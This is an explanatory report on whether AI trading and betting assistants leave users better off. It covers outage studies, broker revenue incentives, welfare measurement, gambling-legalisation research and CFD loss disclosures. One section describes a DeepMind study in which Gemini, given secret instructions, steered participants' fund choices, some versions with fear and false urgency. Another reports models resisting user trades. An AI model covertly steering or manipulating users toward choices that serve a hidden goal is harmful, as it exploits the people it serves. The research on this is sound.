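Shares that attracted more queries also had unusually high trading volume and wider bid-ask spreads. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused the trading, because company news makes people both ask questions and trade. Queries around company announcements largely rose and fell with media coverage. Because spreads were wider, people who traded a share when it was attracting more queries probably paid more to do so.

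In the same records, Ecker and colleagues found that users were more likely to keep using a chatbot after concise answers that correctly signalled which way a share would move, and less likely to after long answers or answers full of references. The first finding is fairly encouraging, since it means that accuracy helps the platform as well as the user, but a lucky guess about the direction would look just as accurate. A company that designed its assistant purely to keep people chatting would also have a reason to cut the sources that let users check its claims.

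### Trading during ChatGPT outages

The best evidence that chatbots affect trading volume comes from ChatGPT outages. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of Singapore Management University, who identified eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours. While ChatGPT was down, trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

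The outages came on different days and at different times, so the market's usual daily pattern probably doesn't explain the fall. The researchers also searched the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times. As in He's study of ChatGPT outages, investors didn't control the timing.

Trading volume dropped about half an hour after a ChatGPT outage began. The delay suggests that people were using ChatGPT for research and trading later, because volume would have dropped immediately if they had been using it to place orders. Volume also fell more for companies that had released news that day, when there was more for a chatbot to explain. Many agents now place orders themselves, so an outage today could affect volume sooner.

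A 10% fall is surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old. Lin compares it with earlier research, which found that power cuts affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3–7% on the first full day. Lin's study covers thousands of trades but only eight outages, and the shortest ended within half an hour. A few unusual afternoons could therefore have influenced the result, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A larger study by He found a 6.3% fall in retail trades.

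Neither figure measures how much ChatGPT adds to trading over a whole year. An investor who can't get an answer during an outage at 11 a.m. may still make the same trade at 2 p.m. People who rely on a chatbot every day may also trade less during an outage than they would if they had never used one.

The Singapore study doesn't show who gained either, because trading volume doesn't measure profit. Cheng and his colleagues found a bigger drop in trading among institutions than among retail investors, and concluded that ChatGPT had increased the institutions' advantage, though they could not see what anyone had asked it. Several of their measures suggested that share prices reflected information better when ChatGPT was working, but more accurate prices can help index fund investors while making it harder for active traders to find bargains.

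An increase in trading of this size would not necessarily leave users worse off. If volume is 10% lower without the chatbot, it is about 11% higher with it. For a trader with no edge who turns over a $10,000 account 60 times a year at a cost of $1,800, trading 11% more would raise the cost to about $2,000. To make up for the extra $200, the chatbot's help would have to earn him only 3 cents more per $100 of shares he buys. To cover all of his trading costs, it would have to earn him 30 cents more per $100, which is much harder.

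### Points, prizes and notifications

Regulators have run experiments on simulated trading platforms to test other ways that apps affect trading. The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, published one in 2022, *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing*. Participants who earned almost worthless points for buying and selling shares made 39% more trades than those who got no points. Another group saw a list of the most heavily traded shares and traded those shares 14% more.

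*Digital engagement practices* (2024) describes a similar experiment that Britain's FCA ran with over 9,000 people. Notifications increased the number of trades by about 11%, and prize draws increased it by about 12%.

Both experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of an app, so the features almost certainly caused the extra trades. The size of the effects on real customers is less clear. They could be smaller, because people may trade more freely with play money and the novelty of points could wear off within weeks. They could also be larger, because a real app can send notifications for years.

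Neither experiment included an AI assistant. But notifications and lists of popular shares mainly affect what people notice, and an assistant could do the same with messages tailored to each customer. "Chip shares are moving today" might not interest someone who owns shares in a railway company. An assistant that can see the customer's holdings could instead write that the railway's biggest competitor has just cut its forecast. That would be more useful to the customer and more likely to lead to a trade, so whether it helped would depend on how good the trade was.

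Robinhood was working on more personal notifications before it launched its agents. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Tenev said that the growing number of products made it more important to put "the right things in front of the right customers". He mentioned changes to the home screen, search and notifications, and promised more personalisation during 2026. He didn't say whether "right" meant most useful to the customer or most likely to get a response.

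### Steering people's investments

Notifications influence which investments people think about, but a chatbot can also respond to their objections. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could push people towards a particular choice (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments on finance, health and public policy.

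In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in pounds or rupees) between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns, aiming for the most profit over five years. Some then chatted with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one of the funds. The others read cards with analysts' opinions favouring one fund. Finally, everyone divided the money again.

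The secret instructions came in two versions. One told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or creating false urgency. The other gave the model the same goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up.

Both versions of the chatbot influenced participants more than the cards did. Participants who already leaned towards the favoured fund were more likely to strengthen their preference, and those who leaned the other way were more likely to switch. The manipulative version did better than the honest one only at strengthening existing preferences. So a company could steer its customers by giving its chatbot a hidden goal, without making it lie to them.

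Participants also received a bonus in real money, $1 in the United States, which they could keep or invest using the split they had chosen. They were told it could double, keep its value or halve. Talking to either version of Gemini made participants more likely to invest the bonus. Investing wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the average gain would be about 17% if the three results were equally likely.

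Gemini was more effective in finance than in health or public policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped participants understand the details of the funds better than cards did, which would be a benefit of chatbots. The experiment can't separate this benefit from the effect of steering, because no participants talked to a chatbot that had no goal. It also looked at a single decision, so it doesn't show whether steering makes people trade more often.

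There is no evidence here that any broker gives its assistant a hidden goal like this, but an assistant could steer customers without one. Suppose a broker tests two versions of an assistant on 10,000 customers each and keeps the one whose users are more active. If that version makes options sound slightly more attractive, the broker may steer people towards options without anyone having planned it. Rules on persuasive design would have to cover this case as well as deliberate manipulation.

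The same persuasion could also protect users. Some participants talked to a model that argued for the safer fund, and a broker could have its assistant argue for fewer trades.

### When software holds people back

Some AI models already discourage trading. On Robinhood's July call, Tenev said that many models aren't used to trading and "sometimes they'll fight you", so customers have to work hard to get the agent to do what they want. He said the company was working on both this problem and the other source of friction for agent users, the difficulty of connecting an outside AI program to Robinhood.

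Some of this friction may be valuable to customers. When a model doesn't immediately buy a risky option, its user has another chance to reconsider, much like the confirmation step that agents can remove. But Tenev gave no figures on how often this happens or for which trades. If the friction is as strong for index funds as for weekly options, it is just unhelpful. It is also unclear whether the agents that Robinhood launched inside its app in September place trades more readily.

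There is better evidence on *robo-advisers*, programs that build and adjust portfolios by fixed methods and long predate today's chatbots. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied an Indian broker's customers who started using a tool that suggested a better mix of shares. The tool reduced several common biases, including the habit of selling winners and holding on to losers.

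The tool helped customers who had owned fewer than five shares. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and their returns improved. Customers who had already owned more than ten gained little diversification. They traded more after adopting the tool, but their average performance did not improve.

Trading more is sometimes right. Someone with all their savings in the shares of two companies has to trade to diversify, and the cost is usually small compared with the risk it removes. But this takes only a few trades, and a good assistant should then mostly recommend leaving the portfolio alone. A broker that makes money from trading has little reason to design an assistant that gives this advice.

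### Who earns money from each trade

A broker can get most of its revenue from customers' trading. In the third quarter of 2026, transactions brought in $867 million of Robinhood's $1.424 billion revenue, or 61%. According to 钛媒体's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, options brought in $399 million, event contracts $173 million, shares $121 million and cryptocurrencies $120 million. Growth in options and event contracts more than made up for a 55% fall in cryptocurrency revenue, which EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026) also reports.

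Robinhood's revenue from shares and options comes largely from payment for order flow, in which trading firms pay Robinhood for each order whether the customer later gains or loses. Options bring in more than three times as much revenue as shares, so Robinhood has a financial reason to prefer an assistant that gets people interested in options.

Trading firms pay for retail orders partly because retail customers rarely know something the firm doesn't. If a customer sells a share just before bad news, the firm that bought it takes the loss. An assistant that gave users an edge in predicting prices over the next few minutes would make their orders less valuable, and the firms would presumably pay brokers less for them. An edge that took months to appear would matter much less, because these firms usually resell shares quickly.

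Event contracts work in a similar way for the broker. *Robinhood CFO details surging prediction market business as firm posts record revenue* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood's customers traded 13 billion contracts in the second quarter, up from 9 billion in the first, while revenue from them rose from around $104 million to $156 million. Robinhood earned roughly 1.2 cents per contract in both quarters, so nearly all of the revenue growth came from higher volume.

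A customer who buys 100 contracts at 50 cents twice a week stakes $5,200 a year. Robinhood earns 1.2 cents per contract, whether or not the contract pays out. That comes to about $125 a year from this customer, compared with $60 from a year of its Gold membership. If an assistant leads the customer to make one more purchase of the same size each week, Robinhood earns about $62 more a year.

Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, told reporters that the company wants to collect less per trade, especially on less popular contracts. Robinhood has been sending more trades to Rothera, an exchange it runs with the trading firm Susquehanna, and Verma said Rothera has lower fees. Customers will save money if they trade the same amount, but may not if the lower fees lead them to trade more.

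Robinhood also has a new partnership with Crypto.com and its prediction market, OG.com. In return, Robinhood received an initial 1% stake, which could grow to 10% over the next few years depending on how far the companies cooperate, according to 金融界's translation of the October earnings call. Verma did not specify whether cooperation would be measured by trading volume. If it is, Robinhood would have another reason to want more trading.

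Bookmakers have a more direct conflict of interest, because they keep what their customers lose. Someone who stakes $20 a week on single bets with a 4.5% margin loses about $47 a year on average. If a chatbot persuades them to put the same money into four-part combined bets with a 17% margin, they lose about $177, and the bookmaker earns nearly four times as much. The same conflict arises with CFDs when the broker takes the other side of the customer's trade and keeps the risk.

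| Source of revenue | Who receives it | What makes it grow | Does it depend on the user's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for order flow | Broker | More trades, especially in options | No |
| Bid-ask spread | Market maker | More trades | Higher if users trade at bad prices |
| Event-contract fees | Exchange and broker | More contracts | No |
| House margin | Bookmaker | Higher stakes and more combined bets | Yes, the bookmaker gains when users lose |
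| Interest on loans to customers | Broker | More borrowing | Mostly no |
| Subscriptions and data add-ons | Broker, software firm or data company | More subscribers | Only if results affect renewals |
| Model-usage charges | AI developer | More research and monitoring | No |
| Percentage fee on assets | Adviser or fund manager | More money in the account | Yes, the manager gains when the account grows |

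### Flat fees and usage charges

Subscription revenue depends less on trading volume. Robinhood had 5 million Gold members at the end of the third quarter. At $5 a month, they would pay at most $75 million a quarter, or about 5% of revenue. Most of its other non-trading income is interest, including interest on loans to customers. Those loans give Robinhood a reason to want customers to trade with borrowed money, even if they don't trade more often.

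A flat fee doesn't entirely remove the pressure to trade. MonsterGPT charges $77 a month whether a customer places one bet or 100, but customers have little reason to keep paying for betting tips unless they bet. They may also feel they have to trade more to get their money's worth. Someone who makes two trades a month with a $30 data add-on pays $15 per trade. Making ten trades lowers that to $3, which makes the add-on look like better value even if the extra eight trades all lose money.

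A percentage fee on assets brings the adviser's interests closer to the user's. An adviser who charges 0.25% a year earns $25 on a $10,000 account, however many trades there are, and $27.50 if the account grows to $11,000. The adviser still has a conflict of interest when the user would do better to withdraw money, for example to pay off a credit card.

Agents add a newer cost, because AI developers charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Roberts reported in September that Robinhood would offer a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of 2026, and charge the standard token rate for other models. Some data services would also be free for a limited time. Robinhood's executives expected the cost of most transactions to be negligible.

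That may be true of a single order, but constant monitoring could be expensive. If each check of the market costs 2 cents in tokens, one check per trading day costs about $5 a year. A check every five minutes while the market is open costs about $393 a year, nearly a third of the $1,250 in the average agent account. The 2-cent price is illustrative, and a simple check on a cheap model could cost much less.

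Token charges also apply when the agent decides not to trade. An agent that researches 100 ideas and rejects 99 will cost more to run than one that buys the first share it finds. A user who pays for that research and sees only one trade may conclude that the agent isn't doing much, although the rejections could be the most valuable part of its work.

For now, agents bring Robinhood little revenue. Its annual transaction revenue is about 0.9% of customer assets, so the $250 million in agent accounts would bring in just over $2 million a year. Even if those accounts traded ten times as heavily as the rest, they would produce only about 0.4% of the company's revenue. The free model and data make more sense as an investment in future use.

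### What Robinhood tells its investors

According to 金融界, Tenev said in October that use of the agents and trading through them were accelerating, and that growth seemed to get steeper as the company added features and asset types. He presented this as good news for shareholders. Earlier in the year, he had told them that Robinhood Social would "drive discovery and engagement", according to the Robinhood transcript.

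These remarks don't prove that Robinhood wants customers to trade as much as possible. In July, Verma listed three measures of the company's long-term progress: new customer deposits, revenue growth and profit margins combined, and the number of businesses bringing in at least $100 million a year. Trading volume is not among them, and over 40% of the assets Robinhood held at the end of 2025 were in funds, retirement accounts, managed portfolios and cash. Robinhood also has some interest in its customers doing well, because a customer who loses everything stops depositing money, but none of the three measures tracks customers' returns.

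Devin Ryan, an analyst from Citizens, asked on the Robinhood call in July how the investments of customers with agents were performing. Tenev replied, without giving any figures for returns, that customers usually start with a small amount of money and can build sophisticated strategies, that over 100,000 people had opened agent accounts, and that trading volumes were growing.

There is no public data yet comparing the returns of people who use AI trading assistants with those of similar people who don't. Lin told Chong about a study in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. But hedge funds have specialist staff, expensive data and much lower trading costs, so the result is weak evidence about retail users.

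In *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood*, Mazzilli argues that Robinhood's opportunity to make money from agents depends on how much of an edge they give investors. That is plausible over several years, since customers who keep losing will probably leave. In the meantime, customers only have to believe they have an edge to keep trading, and Robinhood earns transaction revenue before anyone can tell whether that belief is right.

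## How to tell whether an assistant leaves users better off

To find out whether AI trading and betting assistants help their users, researchers would first have to decide what counts as help. Profit is the obvious measure, but it leaves out fun and some kinds of harm.

### What to count

*User welfare* is how much better or worse off users are by their own informed judgement. As a rough formula:

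welfare = money gained or lost, compared with a passive alternative + enjoyment + learning − harm

The passive alternative is whatever the user would otherwise have done with the money. For savings, an index fund is a reasonable comparison. If a trader makes 5% on $10,000 in a year when the fund returns 8%, and also pays $10 a month for the assistant, the trader ends the year $420 worse off than with the fund.

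Enjoyment is worth what the user would knowingly pay for it. Learning counts if it lasts, for example when someone learns what a bid-ask spread is and pays less to trade for years afterwards. The last term, harm, covers misjudgement and loss of control. The first term already counts the money lost through these, so harm should include only further consequences, such as credit card interest, lost sleep or arguments at home.

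### Loss per dollar and dollars traded

A user's total trading loss is the average loss per dollar traded multiplied by the number of dollars traded. Suppose someone trades $100,000 in a year and loses 1% of it, or $1,000. If an assistant cuts her loss rate to 0.7% but leads her to trade 60% more, she loses 0.7% of $160,000, or $1,120. Her total loss is 12% higher, even though she loses less per dollar traded.

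More generally, suppose the assistant cuts the loss per dollar by a fraction *a* and increases the amount traded by a fraction *b*. Then:

new loss = old loss × (1 − a) × (1 + b)

The total loss rises whenever (1 − a)(1 + b) is greater than 1, which is the same as:

b > a / (1 − a)

Trading 11% more cancels out a 10% cut in the loss per dollar traded. Trading 43% more cancels out a 30% cut, and trading twice as much cancels out a 50% cut. In the Ontario experiment, almost worthless points led people to make 39% more trades. An assistant that increased trading that much would have to cut the loss per dollar by 28% to keep its users' total losses the same.

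The condition assumes that users lose money on the average dollar they trade. If they make money on average, trading more makes them richer. The condition also leaves out subscription fees, which can exceed a small improvement in trading results. An assistant that saves a user $100 a year in trading losses but costs $120 a year leaves that user $20 poorer each year.

A lower average loss doesn't even prove that any trade got better. Suppose the assistant doesn't change the woman's original $100,000 of trades, which still lose $1,000, but persuades her to trade another $60,000 in shares of very large companies, which lose only 0.2%, or $120. Her average loss is again 0.7% and her total loss is again $1,120. A company could truthfully advertise a 30% lower loss per dollar in both cases, so anyone judging an assistant also needs to see the total loss.

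### Losses as the price of entertainment

People may enjoy the extra trading enough to make up for losing more. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association, the gambling industry's trade group, told Fortune that customers consider sports betting "a good value for their entertainment dollars" and don't expect to profit from it. In *New Study Challenges Common Negative Sports Betting Narrative*, Edelstein (2025) reports that Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, compares sports betting with holidays, concert tickets and cosmetic surgery, which people also borrow money for. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket's Loss Statistics Hide a Different Reality* makes the same argument about prediction markets, since 63.5% of Polymarket accounts had lost less than $1,000.

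The argument that betting losses are the price of entertainment is good when people know the price, as they do when they buy a cinema ticket. But the frequent bettors in Brown and colleagues' study expected to break even. Brown and colleagues also cite research in which lottery players did not overestimate their returns on average, so the argument seems stronger for lottery tickets than for sports bets.

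The cost of betting is especially hard to see on parlays. American sportsbooks kept an average of 9% of all stakes in 2023, but they reportedly keep 20–30% of the money staked on parlays. In the few states that publish separate figures for parlays, these bets attract 25–35% of the money staked and produce 60–75% of sportsbooks' revenue, according to Stanford IFDM.

Another test is whether people wish they bet less. One in five of Brown and colleagues' participants said they bet too much, while over half of participants in an earlier study said they used social media too much. Brown and colleagues also offered a bonus for betting less and asked participants how much cash they would take instead. They calculated that people with no wish to restrain themselves would have valued the bonus at $15.72 on average. Participants valued it at $17.58, so they were willing to give up $1.86 for some help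 with betting less. Most of them evidently did not feel out of control. Researchers who asked only about regret would have found few problems and missed these bettors' much larger mistake about the price.

The entertainment argument also depends on who loses the money. GGB News' *U.K. Study* describes research on about 140,000 British gambling accounts in the year to June 2019. Some 85% of online bettors spent less than £200 on betting that year, a small amount for a hobby, but 0.7% of betting accounts lost £5,000. Brown and colleagues cite British data in which the top 5% of bettors provided 64% of sportsbooks' revenue. In Connecticut, problem and at-risk gamblers make up 7% of residents and provide 71% of the revenue from legal gambling, according to research cited by Fortune. The industry may therefore be right that most customers are paying for entertainment, but most of its revenue may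 come from customers who are not.

Large losses aren't always a mistake, because some heavy bettors are rich and know what they are paying. In Brown and colleagues' sample, the people who bet the most were less overoptimistic than the others. But the biggest losers in Britain tended to live in less well-off areas, according to Legal Sports Report's *UK Gambling Study Could Hold Clues For US Sports Betting Market*.

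### Household finances after legalisation

If betting were simply entertainment, people would probably pay for it by spending less on other entertainment. Economists can check this because American states legalised sports betting at different times after a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. They compare how household finances changed in states that had just legalised it with how they changed over the same months in states that had not. If savings fell by $50 in the first group and $20 in the second, they attribute the $30 difference to legalisation. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without legalisation.

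Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, studied bank and credit card records from 230,171 households, covering 26 launches of online betting up to September 2023. Households that took up betting deposited an average of $180 a quarter with sportsbooks. After legalisation, households' net deposits into brokerage accounts fell by about 14% relative to those of households elsewhere. Spending on lotteries and online poker did not fall, and spending on restaurants and cable television rose.

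Households invested just under a dollar less for each dollar they deposited with a sportsbook. Bloomberg reported a figure of just over $2 from an early draft of the study, and Semafor repeated it in July 2026 as if it came from a different study. Even the lower figure matters for judging whether users are better off, because it means the realistic alternative to betting was often investing. A household that invested $180 a quarter at 6% a year would have about $9,700 after ten years.

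Households with little financial slack fared worst. Their credit card debt rose by about $368, or 8% of the average balance, compared with other households, and they overdrew their bank accounts more often. Baker and colleagues report in a 2026 version of the paper that the effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings.

Reason Foundation's *Legalizing sports betting is the right call* fairly objects that the data are private, come from a non-random selection of accounts and don't show anyone's total assets. A further weakness is that the dollar-for-dollar estimate assumes legalisation changed men's investing only through betting. Baker and colleagues calculated the estimate using the account holder's predicted gender as a stand-in for interest in betting, since men do about three-quarters of it.

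In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio studied the credit reports of about 7 million Americans. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after states legalised any sports betting, and by about 12 points when states that already had in-person betting added online betting. Bankruptcies and late payments also increased. In one version of the paper, online betting raised the likelihood of bankruptcy by about 25%, or roughly 30,000 extra bankruptcies a year, according to *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* in the Daily Citizen, a publication of the Christian campaign group Focus on the Family.

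In *Sports Betting Across Borders*, Goss and Mangrum (2026) found much smaller average effects in a different set of credit reports. The median credit score fell by about one point, and the share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7%. By their measure, only 3.1% of the population took up betting. If the new bettors account for the whole increase, their own rate of late payment rose by about 10 percentage points (0.31 divided by 0.031). Goss and Mangrum warn that this calculation also assumes the new bettors' finances were not already getting worse.

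The same arithmetic makes the 12-point fall in credit scores hard to believe. If only 3.1% of people took up betting and nobody else's score changed, new bettors' scores would have had to fall by an average of nearly 390 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. The true share of new bettors is higher, because Goss and Mangrum counted only those who made a deposit in a given quarter. But even if 12% of people had started betting, their scores would have had to fall by an average of 100 points. The estimate for online betting also depends on a small group of states, since UCLA Anderson Review counts only eight that allowed in-person but not online betting at the end of the period studied in an earlier version of the paper.

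Mandel's figures suggest the same. According to Edelstein, consumer bankruptcies fell by 40% between 2019 and 2024 in states that legalised mobile betting by 2021, compared with 34% nationally. If betting had raised bankruptcies by 25%, they would probably have fallen by less than 20% in those states. Other factors may have reduced bankruptcies there, and state totals are too crude to rule out a smaller effect, such as a rise in late payments from 10.7% to 11.0%.

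Mandel also argues that the pandemic distorted the academic studies, because the national savings rate rose to nearly 25% and then fell to 2.5%. A difference-in-differences comparison removes shocks that affect every state equally, but not those that hit some states harder. Walker and Evans, in *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations*, also see serious flaws in three influential 2024 working papers.

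*Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) found that legalisation left more households without enough food. The effect came and went with the American football season, lasting three to five months each time, which makes the pandemic a less convincing explanation for these results. The paper's rough estimate is 284,000 additional households a year across nine states. Together, the studies make it likely that online betting seriously harms a minority of households, but their estimates of the average effect on credit scores differ by a factor of about ten.

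### What informed users would choose

Credit reports don't measure how much people enjoy betting, so economists try to weigh that enjoyment against the losses by estimating what people would choose if they knew the facts. Brown and colleagues start with the difference between what bettors think they pay and what they really pay, which was 7.5 cents per dollar bet. They then estimate how much less people would bet if the price rose by that difference, because telling bettors the true price should have the same effect.

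Suppose a man stakes $600 a month believing that betting costs him nothing, but would stake only $300 if he knew that it cost 7.5 cents per dollar. He loses $45 a month on average on his $600. Halving his stakes is realistic, since participants predicted that they would bet about a sixth less if the odds got 2% worse, which compounds to about half at 7.5%. He would make the first $300 of bets even if he knew the cost, so they are worth the money to him. The other $300 are worth between nothing and 7.5 cents per dollar to him, or about 3.75 cents on average, but cost 7.5 cents. His mistake therefore leaves him about $11 a month worse off, a quarter of his losses.

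Ignoring this man's enjoyment would overstate the damage to him by a factor of four. Brown and colleagues also asked participants how much money they would want to give up betting for 30 days. On average, participants wanted more than the estimated cost of their overoptimism, which suggests that a ban would make bettors like these worse off.

The method treats everything except the measured mistakes as a genuine preference. If people also bet out of habit or because of an unmeasured misunderstanding, the model counts those bets as enjoyment and makes betting look better than it is. Brown and colleagues also count the thrill of expecting to win as real enjoyment, even when the expectation is false. That is defensible, but it means an assistant could raise measured welfare by making its users more hopeful.

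Critics may call this paternalistic. Ramamurti, in *The Online Sports Betting Backlash*, describes the usual American view as letting people do what they want if they have accurate information and don't hurt anyone else. Reason Foundation argues that the same worry about money spent on betting would also justify banning most entertainment, including tickets to the games.

But correcting a mistake about the price fits the view Ramamurti describes, because an economist who asks how much someone would bet if he knew the odds isn't questioning his tastes. The objection is stronger for self-control, where the economist has to favor someone's earlier plan to bet $50 over his wish that evening to bet $200. Brown and colleagues favor the plan and acknowledge that some economists dispute this. In their sample, though, most of the estimated harm came from the mistake about returns, and that harm would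 remain even if one ignored self-control.

### A trial that would settle it

None of these studies tested an AI assistant. A trial could do so by recruiting several thousand people who want one, giving it to a random half and putting the rest on a one-year waiting list. Because chance alone decides who gets the assistant, the assistant probably caused any clear difference between the groups at the end of the year.

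The researchers would need records from all of each person's accounts, since someone who moves her trading to another broker will trade more there without trading more overall. Participants could link their accounts to the trial, as the bettors in Brown and colleagues' study did, so the researchers wouldn't need a broker's or bookmaker's permission to see the data. The household studies are a reason to record savings and credit card debt as well.

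The main outcome would be each user's return after all fees, compared with an index fund for investors and with not betting for bettors. The researchers should also track turnover, to tell whether any change came from better trades or fewer trades, and leverage, because borrowing makes a lucky year look like skill.

Averages can hide serious harm. If an assistant makes nine users $100 richer and the tenth $800 poorer, the average gain is $10. The trial should therefore compare the worst-off tenth of the assistant group with the worst-off tenth of the waiting list.

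Deposits soon after a loss may mean that someone is trying to win the money back. The trial should compare them with deposits after gains, since some people add money every payday. People can also chase losses in ways that deposits don't show. InGame describes a study in which bettors who had lost the day before switched to longer odds without staking more, so the trial should record the odds too.

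At the end of a year, researchers could ask a random half of users how much they would pay to keep the assistant, and ask the other half the same question after showing them their results next to those of an index fund. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of the assistant's apparent value came from users misjudging how well they had done.

The trial would have to be large because returns vary so much from person to person. If they typically vary by 30 percentage points, the trial would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Measuring the worst-off tenth reliably would take more people. That is a lot for a university study, but a small fraction of the Robinhood customers who already have agent accounts.

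Researchers should count people in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop using the assistant. Many of those who quit will have lost money, so leaving them out would make the assistant look better than it is.

### Why volunteers mislead

A company could more easily compare customers who chose to use its assistant with those who didn't, but this would reveal little about the assistant's effect. Suppose 10% of a broker's customers turn over their accounts 60 times a year and the rest only twice. Half of the heavy traders adopt the assistant, compared with 5% of the others. Even if the assistant doesn't change how much anyone trades, its users will average about 33 turnovers a year and non-users about five. A critic could wrongly conclude that the assistant makes people trade six times as much.

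Selection bias can also make an assistant look better than it is. If the people who adopt it are richer and know more about investing than other customers, they may do better even without it. Comparing the same people before and after they adopt it doesn't solve the problem, because people often start using a trading tool when something else in their lives has changed, such as their job.

Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but only among people who agree to take part. In Brown and colleagues' study, 545,197 people saw the adverts, 2,062 signed up and 444 were in the final sample. Those 444 scored 2.9 on average on a standard questionnaire about problem gambling, compared with 6.8 for weekly sports bettors in a national survey. A trial with volunteers like these could find an assistant harmless when it harms the typical user. A broker could avoid this problem by offering the assistant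 to a random selection of its customers, then comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

### The same scorecard for three assistants

The scorecard has the same items for every kind of assistant, but what counts as a good result depends on what people use the assistant for.

| | Stock assistant | Betting assistant | Forecasting assistant, no money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
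| Passive alternative | An index fund | Not betting, and often saving the money | Not forecasting |
| Money | Return after fees, minus the fund's return | Loss per dollar times dollars staked | Subscription fee only |
| Effect of heavier use | Usually a larger shortfall | Usually a larger loss | More time spent |
| Enjoyment | A side benefit for most savers | The main benefit | Often the main benefit |
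| Learning | Users diversify and trade less | Users can state what a bet costs | Users forecast better without help |
| Harm to look for | Leverage, losses in the worst-off tenth | Deposits after losses, debt | False confidence in markets with real money |

A stock assistant can leave users better off without picking good shares. If each round trip costs 0.3%, persuading a trader with no edge to turn over a $10,000 account 10 times a year instead of 60 saves him $1,500. The assistant would still look like a failure if it were judged by customer activity.

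Enjoyment matters more for a betting assistant. If a chatbot persuades someone who bets $20 a week to switch from single bets to four-part parlays, she loses about $130 more a year. She is better off only if she would knowingly pay that for the extra excitement. Some people would, and the assistant can find out by telling them what each kind of bet costs and letting them choose.

When no money is at stake, users lose only time by using an assistant more, and their learning is easy to measure with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If users' scores on questions they answer alone improve over the year, the assistant has taught them something. They may then feel ready to bet on Kalshi, but better scores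 won't make them money there unless they also forecast better than the market price.

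## Telling users the odds

Many traders and bettors overestimate their chances of making money, so an obvious remedy is to require sellers to tell them how earlier customers did. European brokers have had to do this since 2018 for CFDs, which are leveraged bets on price changes. Companies that sell AI assistants for other products have no comparable duty.

### The CFD warning

In March 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, agreed to require every broker to publish the percentage of its own retail contract for difference (CFD) accounts that had lost money. It agreed limits on leverage at the same time. The disclosure rule took effect that August as a temporary measure, and a year later national regulators took over.

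ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) and the current British version, the FCA's *Restrictions on the retail marketing, distribution and sale of contracts for differences*, define the figure the same way. Every three months, the broker adds up each account's CFD gains and losses over the previous 12 months, including those on open positions, and subtracts all charges. If the total is below zero, the account has lost money. Suppose a customer made £150 on closed trades, is down £120 on one he still holds, and has paid £40 in charges. His total is a £10 loss, so his account is counted among those that lost money.

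When calculating the share of accounts that lost money, the broker leaves out accounts that held no CFDs during the year, since including them would lower the percentage. It also ignores deposits, so adding money to an account can't hide a loss. And it counts losses on trades that customers haven't closed.

In Britain, the warning must state what percentage of the provider's retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs. On a website or app, it must have its own border and stay at the top of the screen as the customer scrolls. Websites must also repeat it on every linked page. If an advert is too short for the full text, the broker can use a one-line version with a link. ESMA (2018) published examples of poor practice, such as pop-ups that appear only on a customer's first visit and warnings placed on an FAQ page.

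Customers can use the figures to compare brokers. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds*, the loss rate was around 68% at IG and CMC Markets, 76% at Plus500 and over 81% at Swissquote. But a lower rate doesn't prove a broker treats its customers better, because the broker may attract more cautious ones.

A broker can also change its published loss rate by changing who counts as a retail customer. The FCA warns that some firms encourage retail customers to register as professionals or send them to sister companies abroad. Suppose 760 of a broker's 1,000 retail accounts lost money. If it reclassifies 100 of those accounts as professional, 90 of which lost money, its published rate falls from 76% to about 74%, even though no customer's results have changed.

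### Warnings in India and in British gambling

India's regulator, SEBI, has required brokers since July 2023 to show derivatives customers a warning when they log in. The original warning stated that nine out of ten individual traders in share futures and options had made a net loss, and that those who lost money had lost about 50,000 rupees (roughly $600) on average, before transaction costs. Unlike the European warning, it included the size of the loss, but its figures covered the whole market instead of the customer's own broker.

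British gambling companies mostly use slogans. In 2021 they replaced "When the fun stops, stop" with "Take time to think". Neither slogan contains information about the odds, and researchers who tested them found little sign that people bet less after seeing them.

Online casinos in Britain have to make the odds available, often as a "return to player". A figure of 96% means that the game pays back an average of 96p for each pound staked. Someone who brings £50 and plays 600 spins at £1 each therefore loses £24 on average, which is more than the 96% figure may suggest. Users of an AI agent that trades often could likewise underestimate how much a small cost per trade adds up to.

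### Whether warnings change what people do

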